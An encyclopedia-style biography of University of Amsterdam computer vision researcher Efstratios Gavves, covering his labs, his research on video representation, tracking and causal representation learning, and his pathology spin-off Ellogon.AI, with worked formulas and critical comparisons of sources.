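# Efstratios Gavves, computer vision researcher at the University of Amsterdam

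## Education, university posts and research group

Efstratios (Stratis) Gavves is an associate professor of computer vision and deep learning at the University of Amsterdam. Most of his research concerns video, motion, and cause and effect. Readers of AI safety work are more likely to know him as the second author of *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review* (2024), which surveys attempts to reverse engineer neural networks into parts and algorithms people can understand. His doctoral student Leonard Bereska is the first author.

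Computer vision is the branch of computer science that deals with extracting useful information from images and video, such as what is in a picture, where it is and what it is doing. Nearly all of it now uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of connected simple units. A photograph goes in as a grid of numbers, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives an answer such as "bluebird". Instead of a programmer setting the strengths of the connections by hand, training adjusts them over many examples until the answers are right more often. The numbers in the middle layers are the network's representation of the photograph, and they are hard to interpret. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers.

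AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some people working on it care a great deal about representations, because readable representations would let them check what a system is doing instead of judging it only by its answers.

### The doctorate and fine-grained recognition

Gavves trained as an electrical and computer engineer before he came to Amsterdam for a doctorate, which he received on 3 September 2014. His entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of graduates, *E. Gavves, 1985*, lists Arnold Smeulders as supervisor and Cees Snoek as assistant supervisor. Gavves later ran a lab with both of them. His 140-page thesis, *Nuances in visual recognition* (2014), was about fine-grained recognition, according to the biography in *Efstratios Gavves*, a page by Archimedes, a Greek research unit for AI and data science.

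An ordinary recognition program has to tell birds from dogs and oranges (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021), while a fine-grained one has to tell a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute. The Oxford thesis *Advances in fine-grained visual categorization* gives two reasons why this is harder. Animals of the same species look different from one photograph to the next because of pose, angle, lighting and obstructions, and two different species may differ only in some detail that an expert would notice.

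Those details tend to be in particular parts of the body. In *High-Level, Part-Based Features for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, Berg (2017) draws on experimental psychology to explain that having a beak distinguishes a bird from a car, but a starling differs from a cardinal in the kind of beak, which is narrow and yellow on the starling and wide and red on the cardinal. So a program has to find the beaks before it can tell the two birds apart.

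Gavves used alignment, in a sense unrelated to AI alignment, to tell similar categories apart. The University of Amsterdam lists two papers on it among his publications, *Fine-Grained Categorization by Alignments* (2013) and a much longer journal article, *Local Alignments for Fine-Grained Categorization* (2015), both with his two supervisors among the co-authors. Aligning two pictures of birds means working out which region of one corresponds to which region of the other. A bird in profile and a bird facing the camera have their beaks in different places, so a program that compares the pictures point by point may well compare a beak with a branch. Once the pictures are aligned, it can compare beak with beak and wing with wing, and use small differences in shape or colour to distinguish the categories. Similarity between the categories makes alignment easier, because all birds have roughly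 the same body plan, while a bird and a car have no common shape to line up.

Computer vision changed methods during Gavves's doctorate. In 2012 Gavves, Snoek and Smeulders were still publishing on kernels, an older family of techniques for comparing images. In a paper that same year, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues showed how well neural networks could classify photographs. Smeulders said in an interview published by Qualcomm (2020) that it became clear with that paper that neural networks were "so much better" at vision than hand-built rules. Gavves's later work is almost all on neural networks.

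### Leuven, Amsterdam and the question of rank

Most of the dates up to 2015 in the table below come from DeepAI's *Efstratios Gavves*, a profile on an aggregator site. This is a weaker source than a university record, but its year for the doctorate matches the university's. The later dates come from announcements by Qualcomm and the university.

| Date | Post |
|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Research assistant, Informatics and Telematics Institute |
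| 2008–2014 | Doctoral candidate, University of Amsterdam |
| 2013 | Visiting researcher, KU Leuven |
| 2014–2015 | Postdoctoral researcher, KU Leuven |
| From 2015 | Assistant professor, University of Amsterdam |
| By October 2020 | One of the four leaders of QUVA, a lab with the chip company Qualcomm |
| By July 2021 | Associate professor, and a director of POP-AART, a lab for radiotherapy research |

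At KU Leuven, in Belgium, Gavves worked with Tinne Tuytelaars. Before he took the job, they had co-authored the 2013 alignment paper, which came out in the year of his visit. According to Archimedes, he turned from still images to video in Leuven.

Gavves is an associate professor, according to his 2025 slides for a talk called *Grounding Foundation Models in Reality* and the biography on his research group's website, the University of Amsterdam's *Efstratios Gavves*, which was online in November 2026. He was probably promoted between October 2020, when Qualcomm listed him as an assistant professor, and July 2021, when the University of Amsterdam's *AI can help improve precision radiotherapy* (2021) listed him as an associate professor. The university's *Opening of POP-AART lab* (2022) gives his rank as assistant professor again, but the programme for the lab's launch in the Netherlands Cancer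 Institute's *Kick-off POP-AART lab* has "Associate Professor". Somebody at the university most likely copied an old description.

Dutch universities reserve the title "professor" for full professors, and Gavves is not one. People still call him "professor", which is an ordinary courtesy in English. For example, Antonios Vozikis, one of his current students, writes "Prof. Efstratios Gavves" on the website *Learning dynamical systems with deep learning*.

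### Labs that companies help pay for

Gavves belongs to the Video & Image Sense Lab (VIS Lab), a research group that Snoek heads in the university's Informatics Institute. The group includes four smaller labs that the university runs with outside partners, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Video & Image Sense Lab*. Gavves helps direct two of them, QUVA and POP-AART.

The QUVA lab grew out of Qualcomm's 2014 purchase of Euvision Technologies, a University of Amsterdam spin-off that worked on machine learning for images. Qualcomm and the university opened the joint lab in June 2015. Qualcomm funds it, and in 2020 renewed its commitment for another five years. The VIS Lab still listed QUVA among its labs in October 2026. Part of its purpose is to make computer vision work on phones and other small devices, according to the University of Amsterdam's *QUVA lab looks to the past and to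 the future* (2020).

Qualcomm, the lab's sponsor, says it gave the lab autonomy to develop its own work, free of short-term business goals. The project list in *QUVA Lab*, from the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence (ICAI, a Dutch network of such labs), qualifies that claim somewhat. It includes quite general work on video and the geometry of three-dimensional scenes, but also projects a chip maker would want, on compressing data, training models across many devices with little bandwidth between them, and low-precision computing. The lab's autonomy seems to be freedom to choose problems within a field that Qualcomm cares about.

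Qualcomm gets patents as well as papers from its work with the lab. In the 2020 interview, Snoek gave the example of VideoLSTM, a neural network that recognises actions in video and locates them in the frame. Students from the lab built it with Qualcomm's researchers, and it led to three patent applications. Gavves co-wrote the VideoLSTM paper with four others.

In 2020 Gavves led the QUVA lab with three full professors, Smeulders, Snoek and Max Welling. Welling was also a vice president at Qualcomm's Dutch subsidiary. Gavves has the title "Scientific Director" in the university's biography and "Co-director" on his 2025 slides. "Co-director" is more exact, since Snoek is also a director.

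Gavves directs the POP-AART lab (Partnership for Online Personalized AI-driven Adaptive Radiation Therapy) with Jan-Jakob Sonke, who leads research on image-guided therapy at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The lab's partners are the university, the cancer institute and Elekta, a Swedish maker of radiotherapy equipment. They announced a start-up grant from the Rijksdienst voor Ondernemend Nederland, the Dutch government's enterprise agency, in July 2021 and launched the lab on 20 April 2022 with six PhD researchers.

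Radiation treatment takes 3 to 35 sessions, and the tumour moves and changes shape during and between them. A plan made on the first day may therefore miss part of the tumour later on, or hit healthy tissue. The six projects in ICAI's *POP-AART Lab* roughly follow the course of a treatment. Two aim to get better images from the scan that staff take just before each session, which is poorer than a diagnostic scan. A third matches scans of the same body as it deforms. A fourth is on outlining the tumour and the organs around it, with experts correcting the program as it works. A fifth is on forecasting how the anatomy and the radiation dose will change. The sixth uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to work out the treatment plan faster.

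Gavves has also had company funding outside the two labs. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) gave him a grant under its LIFT scheme to develop navigation algorithms for self-driving BMW cars. Amsterdam Data Science's *Efstratios Gavves, IvI, receives NWO LIFT Grant* explains that the scheme requires at least one company to take part and that the private side contributes 25% in cash. Archimedes also names Toyota as one of his industrial partners, for work on robots.

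### Students and teaching

Biographies of Gavves give different sizes for his team. The Archimedes biography lists more than 10 doctoral students, the University of Amsterdam biography lists more than 12 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and the biography for a talk at a Greek university, *Grounding Foundation Models in Reality with Physics- and Causality-informed World Models*, lists 15 doctoral students. All three are undated and the team's membership changes, so the figures do not necessarily conflict.

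Phillip Lippe joined the VIS Lab in September 2020, worked on learning cause and effect from images, and received his doctorate with distinction in February 2025. Miltiadis Kofinas, who names Gavves as his supervisor in the profile *Miltiadis Kofinas*, works on forecasting how objects will move, mainly for self-driving cars. He uses graph neural networks, which treat the objects in a scene as points and the influences between them as links. In one paper, Kofinas, Gavves and Naveen Nagaraja give each moving object its own local coordinate frame, so that rotating the map does not change the forecast.

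Haochen Wang, who received his doctorate in October 2026, wrote with Gavves about finding and outlining every object in a video, including kinds of object that were not in the program's training data. Vozikis, who started more recently, models how T cells, a type of immune cell, chase and attack cancer cells. The mathematical problem is related to that of traffic, because in both cases several bodies move and react to one another, and their motion has to be predicted from recordings.

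The students also work together across these lines. One joint project is fit-a-nef, software for training neural fields, which are small networks that each store a single image or shape. Its *Team* section lists Samuele Papa, Riccardo Valperga, David Knigge, Kofinas and Lippe, with Sonke and Gavves as supervisors. Much of the group's other work is medical. The university's publication list for Gavves includes doctoral theses on stroke imaging by Riaan Zoetmulder (2023) and by Lucas de Vries and Mahsa Mojtahedi (both 2025).

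Bereska arrived in October 2021, according to *Old News*, the news archive of the University of Amsterdam's VIS Lab. His work on AI safety is somewhat unusual in Gavves's group. Gavves's talk biography lists subjects for his 15 students ranging from physical laws and causal learning to video, generative models, tissue analysis and radiotherapy, but not alignment or interpretability.

Gavves teaches the deep learning course in Amsterdam's master's programme in artificial intelligence, and the course material is free to read online.

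### Companies and personal grants

He co-founded Ellogon.AI, a university spin-off that applies AI to cancer pathology. Archimedes also lists him as a co-founder of LYDS.AI. His 2025 slides list "LYDS Partners" instead, and neither source includes a description of the business.

Gavves received two personal grants in 2020, a Starting Grant from the European Research Council in September and a Vidi from NWO in November. Vidi grants are for researchers some years past the doctorate who want to develop their own line of research. According to his talk biography, both grants fund research on the "Computational Learning of Time" in video and other data that change over time. He is also one of the lead researchers in ELLIOT, a larger project under Horizon, the European Union's research programme.

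## Research on video, tracking, and cause and effect

The work on time that both grants support began during Gavves's stay in Leuven, where he and his colleagues tried to recognise actions from the order of events in a video. He later worked on tracking objects in video and, since about 2020, has worked on forecasting and on cause and effect.

### Rank pooling and dynamic images

In *Rank Pooling for Action Recognition* (2015), Fernando, Gavves and colleagues proposed a way to summarise a video that keeps the order of its frames. A common way to recognise actions at the time was to compute a list of numbers for each frame and average the lists, which loses the order. Order matters because a film of someone sitting down contains nearly the same pictures as a film of someone standing up, in reverse.

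Their method, rank pooling, fits a separate linear function to each video. The function multiplies every number in a frame by a weight and adds up the results to give the frame a score, with the weights chosen so that later frames score higher than earlier ones. Weights that put the frames in the right order must reflect how the picture changes from beginning to end, so they can serve as a summary of the video. An ordinary classifier then learns to recognise actions from these summaries.

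Bilen, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *Action Recognition with Dynamic Image Networks*, with Gavves as third author, applied the idea directly to pixels. For a video of T frames, they look for the weights d that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ/2 · ‖d‖² + 2/(T(T − 1)) · Σ max(0, 1 − S(q) + S(t))

The sum runs over every pair of a later frame q and an earlier frame t, and S is a frame's score. A pair adds a penalty unless the later frame scores at least 1 higher than the earlier one. The first term keeps the weights small.

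A shortcut is also possible. It starts with all the weights at zero, so every frame scores zero and every pair incurs a penalty. The first correction to the weights is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of the later frame minus the earlier one. For three frames, that sum is (f₂ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₁) + (f₃ − f₂) = 2f₃ − 2f₁. In a video with only four pixels, for example, a bright dot might move from pixel 1 to pixel 3 while pixel 4 shows a background lamp that stays on.

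| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weights (2f₃ − 2f₁) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Average of the frames | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | |

The scores rise from frame to frame, as they should. The lamp doesn't affect them because it never changes. If the film runs backwards, the weights become 2, 0, −2, 0, while the average stays the same. Since there is one weight per pixel, the weights form a picture, which Bilen and colleagues call a dynamic image. A network trained on photographs can take it as input, just as it would a photograph.

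Fernando and colleagues tested rank pooling on Hollywood2, a set of 1,707 clips from 69 films. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a program ranks the clips that show an action above those that don't. Adding rank pooling to a standard method raised the score from 62.9 to 70.0. The score for handshakes rose by 17 points and the score for answering the phone by 14. The score for driving a car did not improve, probably because the standard method could already recognize the action from the sight of the car. Deleting a random fifth of the frames made no significant difference.

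Rank pooling did less well with numbers from a neural network, scoring 32.2 alone against 39.0 for plain averaging, although the two together reached 46.4. Dynamic images avoid the problem by pooling the frames before the network receives any input. On UCF101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 actions, a network classified 57.2% of videos correctly when given one dynamic image per video, against 52.6% with one average image. The shortcut lowered accuracy by two or three points and ran about 45 times faster.

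The best system in the dynamic image paper combined dynamic images with ordinary frames and estimates of the motion between frames, and reached 95.5% on UCF101. A rival called I3D had already reached 98.0%. I3D's filters extend through time as well as across the picture, so the network learns how to use motion during training instead of relying on a fixed formula. It was also trained on 300,000 extra videos, and reached only 93.4% without them. Data on that scale seems to have removed most of the reason for summarising a video by formula, and networks trained directly on video replaced dynamic images. Gavves also moved to such networks, and is a co-author of SIGMA, a method presented in 2024 that hides parts of a video and trains a network to predict what is missing.

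In its biography of Gavves, Archimedes credits him with having "pioneered dynamical video representations" in 2014. He shares that credit with Basura Fernando and Hakan Bilen, who were each first author on one of the two papers. Motion history images, which also compress a video's movement into one picture, date from 2001, though they scored only 46.6% on the UCF101 test.

### Siamese tracking

Tracking means following one object through a video, given only a box around it in the first frame. Most leading trackers of the time updated their model of the object throughout the video. This helps when the object turns or the light changes, but a tracker that slips onto the background for a few frames will start learning the background.

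Tao, Gavves and Smeulders (2016), in *Siamese Instance Search for Tracking*, did no updating at all. Their tracker, SINT, compares each new frame with the first one, using a Siamese network, which is one neural network applied to two images to judge whether they show the same thing. Training uses pairs of image patches from videos in which people have already marked the object. For each pair, the network turns both patches into lists of numbers, and D is the distance between the lists. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

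L = ½ · y · D² + ½ · (1 − y) · max(0, ε − D²)

where y is 1 if the patches show the same object and 0 if they don't. Matching patches cost more the further apart they are. Patches that don't match cost something only while D² is below the margin ε. If the margin is 1, for example, a matching pair with a D² of 0.2 costs 0.1, a non-matching pair at the same distance costs 0.4, and a non-matching pair with a D² of 1.5 costs nothing. Tao and colleagues took 60,000 pairs of frames from a video collection called ALOV and drew 128 pairs of boxes from each.

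The network stays fixed after training. In each new frame, SINT tries boxes of three sizes at points on circles around the object's last position and picks the one most similar to the object in the first frame. It then adjusts the edges of that box.

On OTB, a benchmark of 50 videos, SINT scored 62.5 and the best earlier tracker, MUSTer, scored 62.1. The score is the percentage of frames in which the overlap between the predicted and true boxes exceeds a threshold, averaged over a range of thresholds. SINT's result is impressive mainly because it is much simpler than MUSTer. SINT could also find an object again after a long absence. In a Star Wars clip of 12 shots, Yoda appears in only six, and the matching score rose when he came back. But in another video SINT jumped from a Jamaican sprinter to another runner in the same uniform, and it had trouble when something covered most of the object.

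The Siamese training accounts for less of this than one might expect. A standard network trained only on photographs scored 42.8 in the same tracker, without the final box adjustment. Training it on pairs raised that to 47.4. Removing the layers that blur exact positions, and then training on pairs, gave 53.9, and a much larger network that combined several layers gave 59.2. In the two places where the paper isolates the effect of training on pairs, it added four or five points, out of a total gain of about 16.

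The Archimedes biography states that in 2016 Gavves "introduced the paradigm-shifting Siamese algorithms in visual object tracking". The claim can only be about tracking, because Siamese networks go back to 1993, when Jane Bromley and colleagues used one to check signatures. Two groups published Siamese trackers within weeks of each other, too close together for either to have got the idea from the other's paper. Tao and colleagues posted their SINT paper online on 19 May 2016. In June, Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) at Oxford presented a tracker built on the same principle, usually called SiamFC, in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*. They describe SINT and two other trackers that learn from pairs of images as concurrent work. SINT's first author is Ran Tao rather than Gavves.

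The two trackers differ most in speed. SINT scores a few hundred separate boxes in every frame, while SiamFC slides its picture of the object across a larger search area and scores every position in a single pass. SiamFC ran at 58 to 86 frames a second and SINT at 2. In slides from September 2016, Bertinetto and colleagues put SINT about 2% ahead on accuracy on OTB. They also objected that Tao and colleagues had trained it on ALOV, a tracking benchmark with scenes much like those in the tests. The organisers of a major tracking competition had banned training on such videos. Tao and colleagues had removed the 12 videos that ALOV shares with OTB, which eliminated the direct overlap but not the general similarity.

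Later Siamese trackers mostly built on the faster Oxford design, and they improved quickly. *Visual Object Tracking with Discriminative Filters and Siamese Networks*, a 2021 survey, lists scores on one benchmark of 0.592 for SINT, 0.582 for SiamFC and 0.637 for SiamRPN, a 2018 tracker that ran at 160 frames a second. The survey treats Siamese networks as one of two main families of trackers, so the biography's further claim that "virtually all" of the best trackers have adopted them is too strong, at least for 2021. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, have since taken over much of the field, though many transformer trackers still compare a picture of the object with a search area. Gavves was one of the people who introduced Siamese tracking.

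In 2018 Gavves, Tao and Smeulders published a benchmark for long videos with the Oxford researchers, according to the University of Amsterdam publication list. Gavves returned to one of SINT's weaknesses, partly hidden objects, in a 2021 paper with Deepak Gupta and Smeulders.

### Project EVA

Gavves's Starting Grant from the European Research Council is for work on predicting what will happen next, whereas action recognition and object tracking deal with what a camera has already recorded. The University of Amsterdam puts the grant at about €1.5 million over five years. The project, called EVA, is described on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. It is meant to answer questions such as whether a person is about to take something out of their pocket, where a tumour will be in five seconds given how the patient is breathing, and how a glacier will fracture.

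Gavves argues in the description that algorithms at the time could not answer such questions convincingly, and he makes three proposals. The first is to develop "time-stochastic" algorithms, which would account for uncertainty by allowing for several possible futures instead of predicting only one. For example, a person with a hand in a pocket may take out a phone, keys, or nothing.

"Time-intrinsic" algorithms would make time part of the network's own representation, whereas existing ones treat it as an external input or output. Rank pooling is arguably an example of what Gavves was criticising, because it treats a frame's position in the video as the output to predict. Modulated Neural ODEs, which his group presented in 2023, is closer to the proposal. A neural ODE is a network that learns how fast its internal state changes, so it forecasts by running that state forward in time.

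The third proposal, "time-geometric" algorithms, addresses the enormous number of ways things can move. Gavves wants to restrict the network's representation of time to known geometries, so that it doesn't have to learn every possible motion from examples. The local coordinate frames that Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves used for traffic seem to apply a similar idea, since with them a network doesn't have to relearn the same manoeuvre for each direction on the map.

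### CITRIS and BISCUIT

Causal representation learning tries to find underlying variables in raw data such as video and learn which of them cause which others. Without this causal knowledge, a program can make good predictions that don't help with deciding what to do. For example, it might predict from video that a lamp will light up whenever a hand approaches the wall. If it doesn't represent the switch, it can't work out what would happen if the switch were broken. Archimedes dates Gavves's work on causal representation learning to 2021. He did much of it with his doctoral student Phillip Lippe.

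The main difficulty is that video alone usually does not determine the variables. Suppose two numbers, a and b, describe everything that changes in a scene. Then a + b and a − b describe it just as completely, and a network that reproduces the video perfectly may have stored either pair. Interventions can show which pair is right. If somebody changes a and leaves b alone, only one number changes in the right pair, but both a + b and a − b change.

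Lippe, Sara Magliacane, Gavves and three others built a method on this idea in *CITRIS* (2022). It takes in a sequence of images and, for each time step, a list of zeros and ones marking which variables someone has intervened on. With a switch, a lamp and a ball, the list (1, 0, 0) means someone has changed the switch. The list does not include the switch's new position or where the switch is in the image.

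CITRIS compresses each image into a set of numbers z and learns which of those numbers belong to which causal variable. It forces its prediction of the next step to split into separate factors, one for each variable:

p(zᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵗ⁺¹) = Π p(zᵢᵗ⁺¹ | zᵗ, Iᵢᵗ⁺¹)

Here zᵢ is the group of numbers assigned to variable i, and Iᵢ is 1 if someone has intervened on that variable. Each group can depend on everything in the previous step, but only on its own entry in the list of interventions. If the network mixed the switch and the lamp in one group, an intervention on the lamp would also change the switch's group, making the prediction less accurate.

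The proof that this works assumes that the causal rules stay the same over time, that each variable depends only on the step immediately before, and that no variable affects another within a single step. The last assumption is hard to meet in practice. For example, a lamp responds to its switch faster than most cameras can take the next frame. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that CITRIS can't find the correct causal graph in such cases. A follow-up called iCITRIS allows effects within a step but requires "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off completely from its usual causes.

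The interventions also have to be varied enough. If every intervention on the switch also affects the lamp directly, nothing in the data separates the two. Even with good data, the guarantee covers only the parts that interventions affect, which another survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), calls the minimal causal variables. For instance, if people only push the ball sideways, the proof may cover its horizontal position but not its height.

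Someone still has to supply the list of interventions, but a robot in a kitchen has a record only of its own movements, not of which things in the room they affected. BISCUIT (2023), by the same six authors, is designed for this situation. It assumes that each variable behaves in one of two ways at any moment, depending on whether the robot is interacting with it, and it learns which one applies from the images and the robot's movements. The proof covers many common cases, including variables whose randomness is Gaussian noise added to a predictable value. Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT on three simulated datasets inspired by robotics.

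Simulated data are the weak point of this research. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on images from a real physical system whose true variables the experimenters controlled. CITRIS failed to recover those variables. It also failed when synthetic images replaced the real ones, so the messiness of real photographs can't fully explain the failure. The paper gives no definite cause, but notes that CITRIS has many parts that interact during training. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which is about what the right data determine in principle. Training may still not find the solution, which matters just as much to anyone who wants to use the method.

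### World models, robots and "Cyberphysical AI"

Gavves's more recent work uses causal variables in world models. A world model is a learned simulation of an environment, in which an AI system can try out an action before taking it. He published two papers on world models at a major machine learning conference in 2025, one on language agents and one on robots.

In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, John Gkountouras, Gavves and colleagues connect a language model to a causal world model. The system gets its variables from causal representation learning and links them to descriptions in ordinary language. The language model can then propose an action in words, and the world model predicts the result, which the language model receives as text. The combined system planned better than a language model alone, especially over many steps. But the comparison dates from 2024, and language models have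 become much better at planning since then.

*Dream to Manipulate*, by Leonardo Barcellona, Gavves and colleagues, is about teaching robots by demonstration, which normally takes many examples. Their system builds a digital copy of the scene in front of the robot, object by object, in a physics simulator. It then moves and rotates the objects, adapts the demonstrated movement to match, and uses the results as extra training examples. With this method, a real robot arm learned new tasks from one demonstration per task variation.

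Other researchers still cite the causal work. In autumn 2026, *Do-JEPA*, a paper on world models, cited BISCUIT, and *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, on learning causal structure from pixels, cited both BISCUIT and CITRIS. Citations alone are weak evidence of influence, but these suggest that the problem is still open and that people working on it know these methods.

Gavves calls his larger aim "Cyberphysical AI". His personal website, where the latest news is from 2023, describes a "fundamental chasm between information and matter". He means that digital machines and physical machines each work very well alone but are hard to combine. A program can plan a route through a warehouse and a motor can turn a wheel precisely, but a robot that handles unfamiliar objects has to connect the two, which requires some way to predict the effects of its actions. He expects the same connection to matter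 in health care, manufacturing and science. Archimedes's biography of him goes further and presents as his "core scientific hypothesis" the idea that time and dynamics are "the fundamental missing piece in the AGI puzzle" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

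## Ellogon.AI and the choice of patients for immunotherapy

Ellogon.AI, the company Gavves co-founded, works on how to choose which cancer patients should get immunotherapy. Immunotherapy helps a patient's immune system attack the cancer. It can work very well, but it fails in many patients and can have serious side effects. It costs between €50,000 and €200,000 per patient, according to the University of Amsterdam.

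### How many patients benefit

Sources disagree on how many patients benefit from immunotherapy. *Evangelos Kanoulas*, LAB42's 2022 interview with Gavves's co-founder, gives a success rate of 30%. In March 2024 Ellogon's chief executive, Robert Kuipers, told the University of Amsterdam that about 30% of treated patients see *no* results, which would make the success rate about 70%. Around the same time he told Zorg & ICT, a Dutch healthcare trade fair, that fewer than half benefit. UbiOps, a software company that hosts Ellogon's product, reports him as saying that of every 100 cancer patients, 45 get immunotherapy and only 15 benefit, or one in three of those treated.

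The UbiOps figures are close to a published estimate. In 2019 Alyson Haslam and Vinay Prasad estimated that about 44% of American cancer patients were eligible for checkpoint inhibitors, the main type of immunotherapy, and that about 12% would respond to them. This means a little under 30% of eligible patients would respond, so the 70% is probably a mistake, perhaps from inverting the older figure. The response rate also varies a lot between cancers.

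Doctors use biomarkers, measurable signs in the tumour or the blood, to try to predict which patients will respond to immunotherapy. Ellogon started with tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, immune cells found inside a tumour. If a tumour contains many of them, the immune system has at least recognised the cancer. A pathologist looks at a thin, stained slice of the tumour and estimates the percentage of the stroma (the supporting tissue around the cancer cells) that the lymphocytes take up.

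Kuipers says that if ten pathologists look at the same tissue, only three or four will agree. *ECTIL* (Schirris, Voorthuis and colleagues, 2025), which Gavves co-wrote, cites a study that found closer agreement, from 0.77 to 0.94 in three groups, where 1 is perfect. Both could be true, since pathologists who answer 20%, 25% and 30% disagree, but only slightly. Small differences still matter if a treatment decision depends on a cutoff.

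### A university spin-off

Gavves and Kanoulas founded Ellogon in 2019 as a spin-off from the University of Amsterdam, where Kanoulas leads a group that works on information retrieval, the science behind search engines. They had met a pathologist at the Netherlands Cancer Institute who needed help with this kind of scoring, and the institute became the company's partner in 2020.

At first the company had managers but no technical staff. A European Union project called AI-PATH, which ran from October 2020 to January 2022, paid for a specialist. Open advertisements failed, according to the European Innovation Council's *Supporting SMEs in attracting top-notch human capital* (2021). Arun Mukundan, a computer vision researcher whose doctoral supervisor Gavves knew, became the first employee in February 2021. By the end of the project the company had the equivalent of seven full-time staff, and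 by April 2024 it had 15 employees.

Kuipers arrived in early 2021. In an April 2024 interview, Amsterdam Economic Board's *Ellogon.ai is ready to conquer health market*, he says the company was looking at cancer more widely before he arrived and has since focused on immunotherapy. The change may have been smaller than he suggests, because the AI-PATH project description, CORDIS's *The making of smart diagnostic technologies*, dates from before the first hire and already has a lymphocyte count as the leading product.

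Since then, Gavves's role in the company seems to have been mainly scientific. He was still a shareholder in January 2025, when *ECTIL* came out, and the paper credits him with supervision, fundraising and editing. Kanoulas described his own role in 2022 as mostly advisory.

### Finding the cells

A pathologist with a microscope has time to examine only a few regions of a slide. Kanoulas compares this to looking for every two-storey building on a map of the world by sampling the populated areas. A program can examine the whole slide. The scan of one slide can be more than 100,000 pixels on each side, too large for most neural networks to process at once, so the program first cuts it into small square tiles.

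In AI-PATH, Ellogon trained a network to draw a box around each cell and label it as a lymphocyte, a tumour cell or something else. The hard part was the training data, because a biopsy contains millions of cells and no pathologist has time to mark them all. Ordinary training treats everything unmarked as background, so it penalises the network for finding a lymphocyte that the pathologist skipped.

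Ellogon changed the training to allow for these missing labels. This raised the network's F1 score from 65% to 80%, according to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence expert to boost growth of a high-potential digital diagnostics start-up*. F1 combines the share of real cells that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Kanoulas said, "We can now find 80% of the lymphocytes", which describes only the first share rather than the F1 score.

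The company's report says in one place that the result is very close to a pathologist's performance and in another that it is more accurate than a pathologist, and gives no figure for pathologists to support either claim. It also claims that Ellogon was the first to solve the problem. But *WeakSTIL* (Schirris, Engelaer and colleagues, 2021), which Gavves co-wrote, cites several other programs that detect these lymphocytes, including one from 2020.

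To turn detections into a percentage, Schirris and colleagues assume that a lymphocyte has a radius of 4 micrometres, so it covers about 50 square micrometres. Their tiles are 256 micrometres on each side, with an area of 65,536 square micrometres. If the network finds 130 lymphocytes in a tile, they take up about 6,500 square micrometres, or 10% of the tile.

### Learning from one number per slide

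*WeakSTIL* and a related paper, *DeepSMILE*, avoid marking cells. Both appeared online in 2021 and were formally published in 2022. Yoni Schirris, a researcher at the cancer institute and the university, is first author on both.

For *WeakSTIL*, Schirris and colleagues used 286 breast cancer slides. A pathologist had given each slide one label, the estimated percentage of lymphocytes in its stroma. A network that had already learned from unlabelled tissue images turned each tile into a list of 512 numbers. A second, very simple network gave each tile a score between 0 and 1, and the average of these was the score for the slide:

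score = (1/N) · Σ sigmoid(w · hₙ + b)

Here N is the number of tiles, hₙ is the list of numbers for tile n, and w and b are the weights that training adjusts. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a slide has four tiles with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.3. If the pathologist's label is 0.4, training changes the weights to raise the average. One slide isn't enough to determine which tile should have scored higher. But over hundreds of slides, the weights that best fit all the labels should respond to lymphocytes in stroma, because that is what the pathologist was estimating.

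The researchers tested how well *WeakSTIL* separated slides with more than 20% lymphocytes from the rest. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a random slide from the high group scores above a random slide from the low group, which is 0.5 for guessing. *WeakSTIL* reached 0.89, and the group's own cell detector reached 0.75. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the detector, which had to measure lymphocytes across the whole tumour area because nobody had outlined the stroma. In practice, *WeakSTIL* also needed more than one number per slide, because people had to outline the tumour areas by hand so that it could use only tiles from those areas.

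When Schirris and colleagues replaced the first network with one trained on ordinary photographs, the AUC fell to 0.63.

In *DeepSMILE* (2021), Schirris, Gavves and colleagues used similar methods to look for two genetic faults instead of lymphocytes. One is microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA, which makes bowel cancers more likely to respond to immunotherapy. The other, in breast cancer, is a fault in the repair of broken DNA. Laboratories normally find such faults with DNA tests or special stains. Nobody knows exactly what the faults look like on an ordinary slide, so a pathologist couldn't mark them.

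*DeepSMILE* first makes two altered versions of each tile, for example with different colours or cropping. It then trains a network, without labels, to produce similar numbers for two versions of the same tile and dissimilar numbers for different tiles. A second network learns how much weight to give each tile. It uses both the weighted average and the variation between tiles, because a very mixed tumour may be a sign of a genetic fault.

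| Task | Patients | AUC, standard method | AUC, *DeepSMILE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer, microsatellite instability | 360 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer, repair fault, all patients | 1,041 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer, repair fault, without the middle third | About two-thirds of the 1,041 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The last row is an easier task, because it leaves out the patients whose genetic scores were least clear. For bowel cancer, nearly all the gain came from the first step. The standard method with a network trained on tissue reached 0.87, slightly more than *DeepSMILE*. Needing fewer labels is probably more important than the gain in accuracy. With 40% of the labelled slides, *DeepSMILE* did at least as well as the standard method with all of them, though performance on the harder breast cancer task changed fairly little with the number of labelled slides. Schirris and colleagues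 did not test *DeepSMILE* on slides from outside the two collections. Two other groups had scored 0.90 and 0.92 on the same bowel cancer data.

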